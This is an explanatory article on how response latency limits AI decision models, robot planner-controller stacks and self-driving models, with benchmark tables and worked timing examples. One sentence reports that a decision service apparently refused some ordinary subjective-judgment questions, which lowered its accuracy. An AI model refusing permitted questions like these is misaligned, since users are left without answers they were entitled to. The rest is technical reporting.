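OpenAI followed on 6 October with a beta version of its Decisions API, a service that answers such questions with GPT-6 Luna, and made it generally available on 22 October. OpenAI claims that the service is ten times faster than its usual interface. *System1-Arena* reports that it was about nine times faster, taking 140 milliseconds compared with 1,276 for GPT-6 Luna when it writes its answer. But the requests went through different services, which may account for some of the difference.

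Both use the same model, so comparing them also gives a fairly direct measure of how much accuracy is lost when the model answers without writing. Accuracy falls from 71.2% with ordinary GPT-6 Luna to 68.6% with the Decisions API. More than half of that drop comes from four tasks about subjective judgments, where the Decisions API scored 38.3% and ordinary GPT-6 Luna scored 69.0%. Part of the gap on those tasks may be due to the Decisions API refusing some requests, since refusals count as wrong answers. The two do about equally well on most other questions.

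An ordinary open language model can do the same job. The researchers labelled the options A, B, C and so on, ended the input where the answer would begin, and read the probability of each label as the next token. They then divided each probability by the total for all the labels. With two options, 0.30 for A and 0.10 for B would become 0.75 and 0.25. Open models took 21 to 105 milliseconds this way, not counting two that always reason. Gemma 4 31B took 60 milliseconds and was right 73.9% of the time, more often than any of the decision models.

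Most of the speed comes from not generating text, and special training adds none. Decision-2.0-Vega-27B, a decision model made from Qwen3.8-27B, took 228 milliseconds, while Qwen3.8-27B took 105. But the local models ran on idle GPUs, while Jev and the Decisions API answered over a network, so these latencies do not show which design would be fastest under the same conditions.

The special training mainly improves the probabilities. Gemma 4 31B gave its chosen option a probability of at least 0.999 on 87% of the questions, although it was wrong on 26% of them. A program could not use such numbers to decide when to brake as a precaution. *System1-Arena* evaluates the probabilities with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between them and the correct answers, so lower is better. Jev scored 0.349 and Gemma 0.474.

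Deußer, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026) tested Jev independently on 37 datasets in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*. According to the summary in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), Jev beat Qwen3.8-27B on 27 of them, and its probabilities were reliable for multiple-choice questions but needed adjusting for yes-or-no questions. On a dataset about unfair terms of service, choosing a better cut-off raised the score from 0.50 to 0.75. Finding such a cut-off requires labelled examples, which are scarce for emergencies.

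*SO-Arena* (2026) is less favourable to decision models. The 16 open decision models it tested all answered within 0.3 seconds on one H100, but the best scored about ten points below GPT-6 Luna. The benchmarks use different questions and settings. *System1-Arena* switched Luna's reasoning off, whereas *SO-Arena* ran each model as its developer recommends, so Luna may have reasoned before answering. If so, decision models match language models that answer immediately but trail those that reason first.

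The order of the options can also change the answer. Deußer and colleagues found that reordering the options left Jev's accuracy stable, but *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) shows that accuracy can be stable even when many individual answers change. After reordering, such models got many questions wrong that they had previously got right, far more than when they were asked again in the same order. Overall accuracy barely moved because other answers changed from wrong to right. Voting over several orders corrected only some of the errors. In a vehicle, the decision to brake could therefore depend on whether "brake" comes first or third in the list.

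### From single decisions to closed loops

All of these accuracies come from separate questions. *System1-Arena* also tests control loops, with 138 environments that include web shopping, customer service, puzzles, robot arms and driving. In an intermediate test, the model judges single steps from recordings of other agents.

| Model | Latency | Separate questions | Recorded steps | Closed loops |
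|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, read at the answer | 0.06 s | 73.9% | 71.3% | 32.9% |
| Decision-2.0-Vega-27B | 0.23 s | 73.0% | 67.8% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, read at the answer | 0.11 s | 70.2% | 68.9% | 26.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna, writing | 1.28 s | 71.2% | 69.1% | 22.9% |
| Jev | 0.32 s | 72.6% | 67.8% | 17.4% |
| Decisions API | 0.14 s | 68.6% | 67.2% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, read at the answer | 0.08 s | 65.3% | 67.8% | 5.7% |
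| Decision-2.0-Kai-0.6B | 0.07 s | 50.3% | 34.2% | 2.2% |

Models that differ slightly on single recorded steps can differ much more in closed loops. Qwen3.8-27B is only 1.1 points better than Qwen3.5-9B on recorded steps but succeeds more than four times as often in closed loops. The four smallest decision models succeed at most 3.1% of the time. Without writing, GPT-6 Luna scores two points lower on recorded steps and succeeds about a quarter less often in closed loops.

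*System1-Arena* suggests that errors accumulate, but simple accumulation cannot be the whole explanation. If a task needed 20 correct steps in a row, a model that is right 68.9% of the time would finish it less than once in a thousand attempts, yet Qwen3.8-27B succeeds in a quarter of its loops. Most wrong steps must be recoverable, and the larger models are probably better at recovering from them. The recorded steps cannot be used to test this, because they start from situations that other agents reached.

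The decision models Jev and Vega may also be more accurate on single steps than the table shows. They gave no answer to about 13% of the recorded-step questions, which counts as wrong, but answered nearly every time in the closed loops. If their single-step accuracy is higher, Jev's result in the loops looks worse by comparison.

Deußer and colleagues found the same pattern in text-based games. Although Jev beat Qwen3.8-27B on most single questions, it completed 35% of the household tasks in ALFWorld, compared with 54.5% for Qwen. In FrozenLake, a player has to cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole, and the safe route sometimes leads away from the goal for a step or two. Jev almost never took such a step. Qwen had the same weakness, so the cause is probably not specific to decision models. A single pass allows little more than choosing the option that looks best now, which works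 poorly when the route requires a detour.

These results are limited evidence about driving or flying, because the closed-loop averages reflect planning more than timing. Only nine of the 127 environments in those averages keep running while the model decides, and about 40 are versions of one puzzle game, *Baba Is AI*, in which the player wins by changing the rules.

The real-time environments charge each model its median latency. The simulation moves on by that amount, with the previous action still in force, before the new action takes effect. *System1-Arena* reports results by environment only for Jev, with ten attempts at each:

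| Real-time task | Jev's successes in ten attempts |
|---|---|
| Driving through a roundabout | 7 |
| Crossing an intersection | 3 |
| Intersection with two cars, both controlled by Jev | 1 |
| Driving on a highway | 0 |
| Merging into traffic | 0 |
| Flying a quadrotor between waypoints | 0 |

A delay of a third of a second could cause some of these failures, but nobody ran the same tasks with time paused while Jev answered. Other results suggest that speed was not the only problem. Jev also failed all ten attempts to balance a simulated inverted pendulum, even though the simulator paused for each answer. It could choose among only five levels of force, which may have been too coarse. It also failed every attempt to pick up an object with a robot arm and move it, again with time paused. Yet in a paused customer-service environment, where the options were tools and settings, it solved 91%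 of the cases. These results suggest that Jev is much better at choosing between options that people describe in words than at controlling motion.

Using the median latency also makes the real-time tests easier than real use, because no answer ever arrives unusually late.

### Lessons written between games

A fast model's decisions can improve without any change to the model. Pan and colleagues developed TORSI, a method in which a slow language model coaches a fast one between games. In their experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol coached Jev. Jev acts alone during a game, so the 19 seconds GPT-6.1 Sol takes per answer don't delay play.

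Each round has four steps:

1. Jev plays ten practice tasks for each type of game in real time, and the program records what it saw, what it chose, when the action took effect and what happened.
2. Sol studies the failures. It reloads saved positions from those games, with the clock paused or slowed, and tries other actions to see which would have worked.
3. Sol turns what it has learned into short written rules, and Jev tries out drafts of them at full speed while Sol revises. One rule for Mario tells the player to release the jump button before starting another jump.
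4. Jev plays ten different tasks with the new rules, and the rules replace the old ones only if the average score goes up.

The final scores come from a further ten tasks per game, which neither model used for learning.

| Game | Before | After round 1 | After round 2 | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | 21.78 | 25.02 | 23.07 | 25.02 |
| Snake | 14.98 | 19.41 | 26.59 | 26.59 |
| Tetris | 17.73 | 18.76 | 27.77 | 27.77 |
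| Temple | 10.86 | 24.90 | 23.10 | 24.90 |
| River | 8.63 | 13.71 | 24.87 | 24.87 |
| Bird | 7.07 | 14.27 | 16.00 | 16.00 |
| Average | 13.51 | 19.35 | 23.57 | 24.19 |

Jev's average score rose by almost four-fifths on the same tasks at the same game speed. The method does not make Jev faster, so better choices could have avoided a good part of the points it lost by playing in real time. Its live score is now only a little below the 28.31 it scored with the games paused and no coaching, but still far below the 43.85 that Sol scores with the games paused.

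The practice matters more than the advice alone. When Sol only read about the failures before writing rules, the average was 13.08, slightly worse than with no new rules. It was 14.14 after practice by Sol alone, 13.07 after practice by Jev alone, and 19.35 after one round of practice by both. A rule that works in a paused game may lead to an action that comes too late in a live one, and only Jev's own attempts show this. The full version may also have had more practice, because Pan and colleagues did not give every version the same amount.

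The coaching cost $24.39 in total. Having Sol play live itself cost about $0.51 per task, so the same money would have paid for about 48 tasks, nearly all of which Sol would have failed.

The rules also helped models that had no part in writing them. The overall score of the small decision model StartLux 4B rose from 12.22 to 25.05. About four-fifths of that gain came from one game, Temple, where its score rose from 2.04 to 64.51. The larger StartLux 27B improved from 16.62 to 20.43 overall, but its Tetris score fell from 33.12 to 24.08, which suggests that rules that correct one model's mistakes can interfere with what another already does well.

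TORSI resembles distillation in that it transfers a slow model's knowledge to a fast one, but it does so through sentences that an engineer can read and check. It requires returning to the moment before a mistake and trying again, which is possible in a simulator but not on a real road. Pan and colleagues also wrote separate rules for each type of game and did not test them on an unfamiliar one. The fast model may therefore handle emergencies it has practised but lack guidance in a new one, when there is no time to consult the slow model.

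## Pairing a slow planner with a fast controller

In TORSI, the slow model guides the fast one only between games, but many robots run both at once. A large model serves as the slow planner. It processes the scene every so often and sets a goal, such as carrying a bowl to the counter, while a small network or an ordinary program adjusts the machine's movements many times a second to reach that goal. Robot companies often call the planner System 2 and the fast controller System 1, after a psychological theory that divides human thought into slow deliberation and quick intuition.

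### One cycle, layer by layer

*Introducing Helix 02*, from the robot company Figure, describes a humanoid robot that unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes without human help. Figure uses three layers to control its humanoids. System 2, the planner, turns camera images and an instruction into a goal. It passes this goal on as numbers that System 1 has learned to interpret, not as text. System 1 sets a target for every joint, using cameras, touch sensors and the robot's current posture. System 0, a network with only 10 million weights, sends commands to the joints and keeps the robot balanced.

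Figure's *Helix*, which describes the first version, puts System 2 at 7 to 9 updates a second. The table assumes eight.

| Layer | What it sets | Time per update | Updates per planner cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 2 | the goal | 125 ms | 1 |
| System 1 | a target for every joint | 5 ms | 25 |
| System 0 | commands to the joints | 1 ms | 125 |

Suppose a bowl starts to slip just after System 2 has received a camera image. System 0 corrects the robot's balance within a few milliseconds. The fingertip sensors can detect a force of three grams, and System 1 can tighten the grip at one of its next updates, perhaps 10 milliseconds after the slip begins. System 2 finishes its update after 125 milliseconds, but it still sets the goal of carrying the bowl, because its image showed the bowl safely in the hand. If the bowl has fallen, System 2 can't set a goal that accounts for the fall until it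 has processed the next image, about a quarter of a second after the slip. These times assume that each layer finishes one update before it starts the next.

Figure's planner is this quick because it runs on the robot and writes no text. Planners that reason in words take much longer. *Bridging Task Planning and Execution for Language-Conditioned Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) tried three models as the planner for a two-armed robot, with 60 runs each:

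| Planner | Total planning time | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 34.6 s | 5.0% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 41.9 s | 73.3% |
| GPT-o3 | 91.4 s | 80.0% |

The quickest planner was by far the worst, mainly because it put steps in the wrong order or gave them inconsistent details. During the 41.9 seconds that Google's model needed, a controller like System 1 could update its targets more than 8,000 times.

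Designers can keep a large model's latency out of the control loop by querying the model rarely. The robot in *GIVE* (2026) follows pointing gestures and queries Google's Gemini, which takes about 4.65 seconds per query, only at the start of each phase of a task. This approach works as long as the person still wants the same object when the phase ends.

### Movements in chunks

The layer that turns images into movements can itself be too slow. π0.5, a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence, has about 3 billion weights and takes 76 milliseconds to run on a workstation GPU, but the robot needs a new command every 20 milliseconds. The model therefore outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of movements produced all at once. In Physical Intelligence's *Real-Time Action Chunking with Large Models* (2025), each chunk contains 50 movements and lasts one second.

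The simplest way to use chunks is to carry out part of one, then stop and wait for the next. If the robot moves for 500 milliseconds and then waits for 100, it stands still for a sixth of the time. An extra 200 milliseconds of delay raises that to three-eighths.

Computing the next chunk while the current one runs removes the pauses, but the two chunks may follow incompatible paths. The old chunk might take the arm over an obstacle and the new one underneath it. Switching halfway jerks the arm, and averaging the two could send the arm into the obstacle.

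Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, solve this with a method called real-time chunking:

1. The robot starts computing a new chunk while the old one still has movements left.
2. A program estimates how many movements, d, the arm will make before the new chunk is ready. It uses the longest of the last ten delays.
3. The program fixes the first d movements of the new chunk to match the old one, because the arm will already have made them.
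4. The model fills in the rest. The program pulls the next movements towards the old chunk, with a weight that falls to zero, and leaves the last ones free to respond to the new image.

The model refines the whole chunk in several passes, as a diffusion language model does, and the program corrects the chunk during each pass. This lets the model fill in part of a chunk. With d = 6 and a new computation every 25 movements, the old chunk has a weight of 1 for the first six movements, 0.88 for the seventh, 0.19 for the sixteenth and zero from the twenty-sixth.

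There is a limit to the delay that this can cover. If a chunk has H movements and the robot starts a new computation every s movements, the method requires

d ≤ s ≤ H − d

Both conditions can hold only if the delay d is at most half the chunk length H, so a one-second chunk can cover a delay of up to half a second.

Black and colleagues tested the method on a two-armed robot with six tasks, including lighting a candle with a match, plugging in a network cable and folding laundry. They ran 480 attempts, some with an added delay of 100 or 200 milliseconds. Their main measure was throughput, the share of the task completed divided by the time taken.

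| Injected delay | Approximate total delay | Real-time chunking | Stopping between chunks | Averaging old and new chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.12 s | best throughput | lower | lower |
| 100 ms | 0.22 s | unchanged | falls | robot's protective stop triggers |
| 200 ms | 0.32 s | unchanged | falls further | robot's protective stop triggers |

Real-time chunking finished tasks sooner even after Black and colleagues subtracted the pauses from the other method's time, which suggests that the robot also made fewer mistakes. It had a clearly higher success rate in the candle task, which allowed no second try. In 12 simulated tasks that involved throwing, catching and balancing, it succeeded more often than the alternatives, and its lead grew as the delay increased.

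Extra delay makes the robot react more slowly even if throughput is unchanged. With d = 6 and a new computation every 25 movements, each movement relies on an image that is between 0.12 and 0.62 seconds old. An extra 200 milliseconds of delay raises that range to between 0.32 and 0.82 seconds. Shirts and dishes stay still for that long, but a cat or a child may move. In the simulated tasks, computing new chunks more often always improved the results.

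The robot model in *RynnBrain 1.1* (2026) uses real-time chunking and starts a new computation every five movements, although each chunk contains 32. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) criticizes real-time chunking for adding its own delay. For π0.5, the extra corrections raised the computing time from 76 to 97 milliseconds. Its method instead trains the model to cope with delay, which adds no computing time when the robot is running.

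Other robots still finish a chunk before they look again. The humanoid in *CLIFT* (2026) runs Google's Gemini Robotics On-Device, which plans 1.6 seconds of movement at a time and replans only when that movement is finished. If someone moves a cup just after the model receives its image, the arm keeps reaching for the old spot. A separate controller keeps the robot upright, but it only follows the commands it receives, so it cannot redirect the arm to the cup.

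### Speeds of current robot models

NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, an open model for humanoid robots, also has one part that interprets images and language and another that produces movements. Jetson AI Lab's *Isaac GR00T N1.7 on Jetson Thor* reports that the first part takes 13.6 milliseconds, the second 17.2 and the whole process 39.9, or 25 action chunks a second. The process took about 126 milliseconds before optimization, which included storing much of the model at 4-bit precision. The tutorial reports no measurable loss of task success from the optimization.

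Both parts of GR00T run once for every chunk, so the language part is as up to date as the movements. The language part can run this often because it is a small model with 2 billion weights, GR00T runs only 16 of its 28 text layers, and it writes no text. A faster controller underneath still handles the whole body. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, reports that NVIDIA's release of GR00T N1.7 describes using a controller called SONIC for this.

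The planner and the controller can also run at similar speeds. In *NebulaVLA* (2026), the planner updates its guidance about 10 times a second, and the controller runs about 20 times a second.

Google divides the work between two large models but has not published how often either one runs. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, that plans tasks lasting several minutes, and an action model that carries them out. According to *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), the reasoning model can work out the next step while the robot performs the current one. When asked to find when an event happened in a video, the reasoning model was off by 0.96 seconds on average, long enough for a person walking at 1.4 metres per second to cover 1.3 metres. This is an error in judging time rather than a latency,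 so a faster chip would not reduce it.

All these designs need a fast layer already trained for the robot, as *RoboMATCH* (2026) points out. In *Robo-Harness K1* (2026), GPT-6 Astra steered a simulated robot arm itself, with software that helped it interpret the scene. It succeeded in 93.3% of 60 trials but took 7.31 minutes on average, with 83% of that time spent on requests to the model. Astra's decisions were good enough for these tasks but much too slow for handling moving objects.

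### Two language models on one clock

The fast layer can also be a language model. Wen and colleagues tested such a pair, called AgileThinker, in their Real-Time Reasoning Gym. The gym measures time in tokens and has three games: Snake; Freeway, in which the player crosses lanes of traffic; and Overcooked, in which the player cooks soup with a partner.

In AgileThinker, the planner (DeepSeek R1) reasons without interruption, often about a position that is already out of date. Near the end of each step, the fast model (DeepSeek V3) reads the latest position and the planner's unfinished reasoning, then chooses a move. In one game of Snake, the fast model alone went for the nearest food and crashed three moves later. In the same position, the planner had worked out that this food led into a trap, and the pair headed for safer food.

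The table shows scores out of 1, averaged over the three games at medium difficulty.

| Tokens per step | Fast model alone | Planner alone | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

Under time pressure, the pair does much better than the planner alone, and at this difficulty its average is also well above the fast model's. In Snake at 4,000 tokens, however, the fast model alone scored 0.48 and the pair 0.42. When DeepSeek V3.2, a newer model, filled both roles in harder games, the fast model alone averaged 0.42 at 4,000 tokens and the pair averaged 0.39. The planner's advice may hurt performance when it lags too far behind the game.

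The planner and controller do not necessarily need twice the hardware. When they had to share limited computing capacity, the score fell from 0.84 to 0.72 in Freeway and from 0.92 to 0.85 in Overcooked, but rose slightly in Snake.

DeepSeek's service took about 0.047 seconds per token, or more than six minutes for 8,000 tokens. When Wen and colleagues repeated the test in real time with six minutes per step, AgileThinker scored 0.88 in Freeway, compared with 0.24 for the fast model alone and 0.12 for the planner alone. At the 3,431 tokens per second that NVIDIA reports for a smaller model on its Groq chips, an 8,000-token step would take 2.3 seconds. The fast model also needs much of that time, since AgileThinker did best when the fast model could write about 5,000 tokens per step in Freeway and 2,000 in the other games.

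*Learning to Reason in Real-Time* criticises AgileThinker for reserving a fixed amount of time for the fast model, because some moments call for more thought than others. The paper instead trains one small model against a running clock and lets it choose when to stop reasoning. In Frogger and Snake, this model averaged 83% of the available reward on unfamiliar tasks, while a version of AgileThinker based on the same small model averaged 18%. The comparison does not prove that one model is better than two, because the models in AgileThinker had trained only in games that paused while they reasoned.

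The paper also divided failures into "real-time errors", which are losses from not acting in time, and "logic errors", which are losses from a wrong move. The figures below are for an unfamiliar Frogger task with 50 tokens per step.

| Training | Real-time errors | Logic errors | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits for the model | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed limit on each answer | 0% | 76% | 24% |
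| Model chooses when to act | 19% | 12% | 69% |

Forcing the model to answer within the limit removed every late decision, but the model then lost most games through bad moves.

### A planner that writes its own controller

A language model can also write a program that acts as the fast controller. *Gym-Anything-RT* tested this by letting models run scripts that take screenshots, move the mouse and press keys. The scripts can act many times while the model works on its next answer.

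In the game with the rotating keyboard, GPT-6 Astra wrote a script that compared small pictures of the keys with the screen, found each key and clicked it within 200 milliseconds. In another game, where the player has to line up moving gears in a safe, Astra's script tracked marks on the gears, estimated their motion and timed the release of the clutch.

With code, Astra's live pass rate at extra-high effort rose from 9% to 31%, closing a third of the gap to the 75% it reached without code when the game paused. Some of that gain probably has little to do with speed, because code also raised Astra's pass rate on the untimed versions from 66% to 74%. The live gains were smaller at low effort (from 8% to 14%) and for the weaker GPT-6 Luna (from 1% to 5%), so this approach depends on a model that programs well.

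A script can adapt a robot or computer to a task it wasn't trained for, but the model needs time to write the script. The rotating keyboard allows that time because the task stays the same while the keys move. *Gym-Anything-RT* notes that such scripts are hard to write when a program cannot reliably extract the relevant information from the screen, or when the model cannot prepare in advance.

Wen and colleagues found similar limits when DeepSeek R1 wrote programs to play their games. With 16,000 tokens per step, its programs scored 0.96 in Freeway, 0.23 in Snake and 0.46 in Overcooked. Freeway has so few positions that a program can search the possible routes. In Snake, a typical program looked only five moves ahead and missed later traps. In Overcooked, one program kept the cook standing still with an onion because every pot was full, although the cook could have put the onion down and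 served the soup. At 4,000 tokens per step, even the Freeway score fell to 0.35.

### Whether the planner's delay still matters

If the fast layer handles everything urgent, the planner's speed apparently doesn't matter. This is true for the slipping bowl, because System 1 can tighten the grip without a new goal from the planner.

The pairing also works when the planner has foreseen the problem. A planner that detects a child playing nearby can tell the controller to stop if the child comes within two metres. The planner may need ten seconds to work out this rule, but the controller can apply it in milliseconds. Astra's scripts and the rules in TORSI work the same way, since the slow model reasons before the urgent moment.

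Pairing a slow planner with a fast controller does not solve the latency problem when an unexpected event requires new reasoning sooner than the planner can finish it. Suppose a robot is carrying a pan of burning oil to the sink, and someone shouts that water will make the fire worse. The controller can keep the robot balanced and the pan level, but it cannot relate the warning to the goal. If the robot will reach the tap in three seconds and the planner needs five, the robot will pour water on the oil before the planner can change the plan.

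The number of such failures depends on four things:

late failures per hour = surprises per hour × share the controller cannot handle × share of those the planner has not prepared for × share of those that need an answer before the planner can give one

Suppose a robot meets 20 surprises an hour. The controller handles 95% of them, the planner has prepared for half of the rest, and half of those that remain are too urgent for the planner to handle in time. The robot then fails once every four hours. If a faster chip cuts the share that is too urgent from 50% to 10%, the robot fails once every 20 hours. A better controller that handles 99% of surprises would achieve the same improvement with the old chip.

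These shares are invented, and the demonstrations above are too short for estimating the real ones. Figure's four-minute dishwasher run shows that the layers work together in a kitchen, but a problem that arises once every four hours would rarely appear in a run that short.

Stopping can give the planner more time. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work once the area was clear. A robot arm at a table can usually hold still while the planner runs, but a humanoid cannot pause mid-step, and standing still with a pan of burning oil is dangerous. If a person appears suddenly, the fast layer has to trigger the stop, because the planner may detect the person too late.

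### Which layer is in control

Changing the planner can change whether a task succeeds. In the two-armed robot tests, success rates ranged from 5% to 80% depending on the planner, with the rest of the system unchanged. In that sense the planner controls the task, at least when the task can tolerate the planner's delay.

The lower layers limit what the planner can do, however. In *HODAgent* (2026), the planner of a humanoid robot can request a distance to walk, an angle to turn or a named movement. A program checks the request and applies the robot's limits. The next layer divides a walk or turn into short pieces, which a feedback controller carries out. Figure's planner likewise does not choose footsteps or coordinate the arms.

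On a timescale of minutes, the planner decides what the robot does and in what order. On timescales shorter than the planner's delay, the controller determines every movement, and the planner influences it only through the goals and rules it has already set. A company can therefore truthfully say that a language model controls its robot even if the model only chooses the next task every few seconds.

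GR00T complicates this division because part of a language model runs 25 times a second in the layer that produces movements. It is fast enough because it does not reason in words first. Latency is therefore more of a barrier to lengthy reasoning in fast control loops than to language models themselves.

According to Parada, Google tests whether its reasoning model refuses to give the action model unsafe instructions. Such a refusal can prevent a dangerous task from starting, but if a movement becomes dangerous halfway through, the planner can intervene only after its usual delay. Any safety rule that has to take effect faster must be built into the controller.

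## Evidence from vehicles

Driving involves several control loops with very different deadlines. The figures below are rough, and the time available to avoid a collision depends on how far away the obstacle is.

| Task | Typical deadline | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the car stable and the tyres gripping | about 10 ms | 0.14 m |
| Avoiding a collision | 0.1 to 0.5 s | 1.4 to 7 m |
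| Planning a manoeuvre, such as a lane change | about 1 s | 14 m |
| Choosing a route or making sense of an odd scene | several seconds | 70 m in 5 s |

Small fixed programs, such as the one that runs the anti-lock brakes, handle the first task. For the other tasks, a driving model usually plans a path and a faster controller steers along it. NVIDIA's open model Alpamayo 1 plans 6.4 seconds ahead in steps of a tenth of a second, according to *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026). If the next plan is late, the car keeps following the old one.

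Human drivers are slow by these standards. In Marc Green's review of braking studies (2000), drivers who expected a signal took 0.70 to 0.75 seconds to reach the brake pedal. Drivers took about 1.25 seconds when the signal was common but unexpected, such as the brake lights of the car in front, and about 1.5 seconds when it was a surprise. American road designers allow 2.5 seconds to cover nearly everyone.

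A model's latency is not directly comparable with these times, because a model that makes one plan at a time can take up to twice its latency to respond to something new. To match a surprised driver, such a model therefore has to finish each plan in about 0.75 seconds, or slightly less once the delays of the camera and the brake are included.

### NVIDIA's Alpamayo models

The Alpamayo models take in camera images, write a short explanation of what the car should do and why, and then produce a path. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025) introduced the first of them in *Alpamayo-R1* and tried it in a test car, which drove through city traffic without human intervention. They report a latency of 99 milliseconds, just under the 100 milliseconds they describe as the typical requirement for autonomous driving.

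Wang and colleagues measured the 99 milliseconds on an RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell, which is a workstation graphics card rather than a car computer, and they give no distance for the road test. The timing probably comes from the half-billion-weight version of the model, which they used in many of their tests. It includes 70 milliseconds for writing 40 tokens, or 1.75 milliseconds per token. In 1.75 milliseconds, the card can read only about 3 gigabytes from memory. A model with 10 billion weights takes up about 20 gigabytes at 16 bits each, which is too much to read for every token.

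The larger models that NVIDIA released to the public are much slower. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashDrive*, timed Alpamayo 1.5, which has 10 billion weights, at 717 milliseconds on the same type of card. They then reduced this to 151 milliseconds, partly by storing the language part's weights in 4 bits and partly by changing each stage of the work:

| Stage | Before | After | Main change |
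|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding the images | 87 ms | 12 ms | processes only the newest of four frames |
| Reading the input | 165 ms | 47 ms | reuses results from the previous cycle |
| Writing the explanation | 272 ms | 45 ms | a small model drafts eight tokens at a time |
| Producing the path | 193 ms | 47 ms | skips four of eight refinement passes |

Generating text took 38% of the original time, so the model would still have needed 445 milliseconds even if it had generated text instantly. The explanations also follow a template and are only about 16 tokens long. A driving model that reasoned for 1,700 tokens before answering, as Gemma 4 31B does, would need half a minute at the original speed.

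On Jetson Thor, the same model took 3.77 seconds to produce a path before the changes and 0.94 seconds with all of them. The faster version could so take up to 1.9 seconds to respond to a new obstacle, longer than a surprised human would take. Li and colleagues add that planners in real cars typically need several candidate paths to choose from. Producing six paths took 14.6 seconds before the changes and 1.5 seconds after them.

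NVIDIA's newest model for cars, Alpamayo 2 Edge, is far smaller, with 2 billion weights. It runs on DRIVE AGX Thor, a car computer from the same family as Jetson Thor. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) gives the time from camera image to path as 160 to 190 milliseconds, about a quarter of the time an alert driver needs to reach the brake.

This range is the best evidence so far that a reasoning model can meet driving deadlines on a car's own computer, but it is a company figure taken from an AI-generated summary on NVIDIA's page. It is also unclear whether the range covers times when the model writes an explanation. Alpamayo 2 Edge writes one only when needed, which saves time in routine traffic but makes the model slowest in unusual scenes, where a quick response may matter most.

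### What the faster models still get wrong

In the tests by Wang and colleagues, adding the explanation raised latency from 29 to 99 milliseconds. At 50 km/h, the car travels one metre in the extra 70 milliseconds. The explanation also reduced the average gap between the model's best path and the human driver's path in difficult scenes, from 0.99 to 0.87 metres. In 75 difficult simulated scenes, the share in which the car left the road fell from 17% to 11%. Close encounters with other vehicles fell from 4% to 3%, which is within the margin of error.

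The researchers chose hard scenes, but leaving the road in 11% of twenty-second scenes would still be disastrous in real traffic. FlashDrive's results on 100 randomly chosen scenes are no better. The collision rate fell from 0.19 with the original model to 0.15 with the faster one, and the rate of leaving the road fell from 0.41 to 0.32.

Delay probably did not cause these failures. Both teams used the AlpaSim simulator, and the faster model shortened each simulation step from 1.15 to 0.46 seconds of real time, which suggests that the simulator pauses until the model responds. If so, the collisions came from bad paths. The simulator may also have caused some of them, because in the tests by Wang and colleagues the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements and could not brake for the car.

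### Teaching a small model to drive

Developers can also distil a large driving model into a small one for the car. In *Orion-Lite*, Gu, Cavagnero and Dubbelman (2026) distilled ORION, a driving model that contains a language model with 7 billion weights. ORION can write out its reasoning, but it usually drives in a direct mode without writing any. Its language model takes in the scene and produces a list of numbers that summarises the plan, and a separate planner turns those numbers into a path.

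Gu and colleagues replaced the language model with a network of about 0.1 billion weights and trained it in three steps:

1. The original language model processes a recorded scene, and the program saves its list of numbers.
2. The small network processes the same scene and produces its own list.
3. The program adjusts the small network to reduce

total loss = driving loss + average difference between the two lists

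The driving loss penalises collisions, crossing the edge of the road and straying from the recorded path. The student learns from this loss as well as from its teacher, so it can do better than the teacher where the teacher is wrong.

The student took 267 milliseconds per step on a workstation card, compared with 806 for the teacher. It also scored slightly higher on Bench2Drive, a set of simulated routes, with 80.6 points out of 100 against 77.7. The small network runs about 150 times as fast as the language model it replaced and accounts for only about 4 of the 267 milliseconds, so making it even faster would barely shorten each step.

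Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *RT-VLA*, report a much larger speedup for a student of SimLingo, a driving model that comments on what it is doing:

| Model | Writes comments | Time per frame | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo (teacher) | yes | 1,544 ms | 85.07 |
| SimLingo-BASE | no | 41 ms | 85.94 |
| RT-VLA (student) | only afterwards | 34 ms | 85.19 |

The student is 45 times as fast as its teacher, nearly all because it doesn't write comments while driving. SimLingo-BASE, which has no language output, was already almost as fast. Distillation mattered more for driving quality than for speed, since the same student scored only 34.05 without it.

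SimLingo-BASE also scored slightly higher than the version with language. Bench2Drive therefore seems to contain few situations that require the kind of understanding a language model might add, and it cannot show whether distillation preserves that understanding. Gu and colleagues suggest only that a large language model may be unnecessary for standard, reactive planning.

The simulator presumably also pauses for each answer, since SimLingo scored about as well as models that were 40 times faster.

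### Waymo's cars

Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States, uses distillation in its commercial service. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large foundation model with two parts that process the scene. A fast part combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers) to track objects. A slower vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets rare situations. Another component uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and plan the car's path.

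If a vehicle is on fire ahead, the lane beside it may be free, so the car's fast driving system finds nothing in the way. The slower language model can recognise the fire and prompt the car to turn around or take another route. The model advises the planner but does not steer, and its advice is still useful a few seconds later because a fire is visible from a distance.

Waymo adapts the foundation model to driving, which produces a teacher model too big to run in a car in real time. It then trains a smaller student model with a similar structure to run on board. Separate software in the car checks each path before the car follows it. Waymo gives no latency or update rate for any of these parts.

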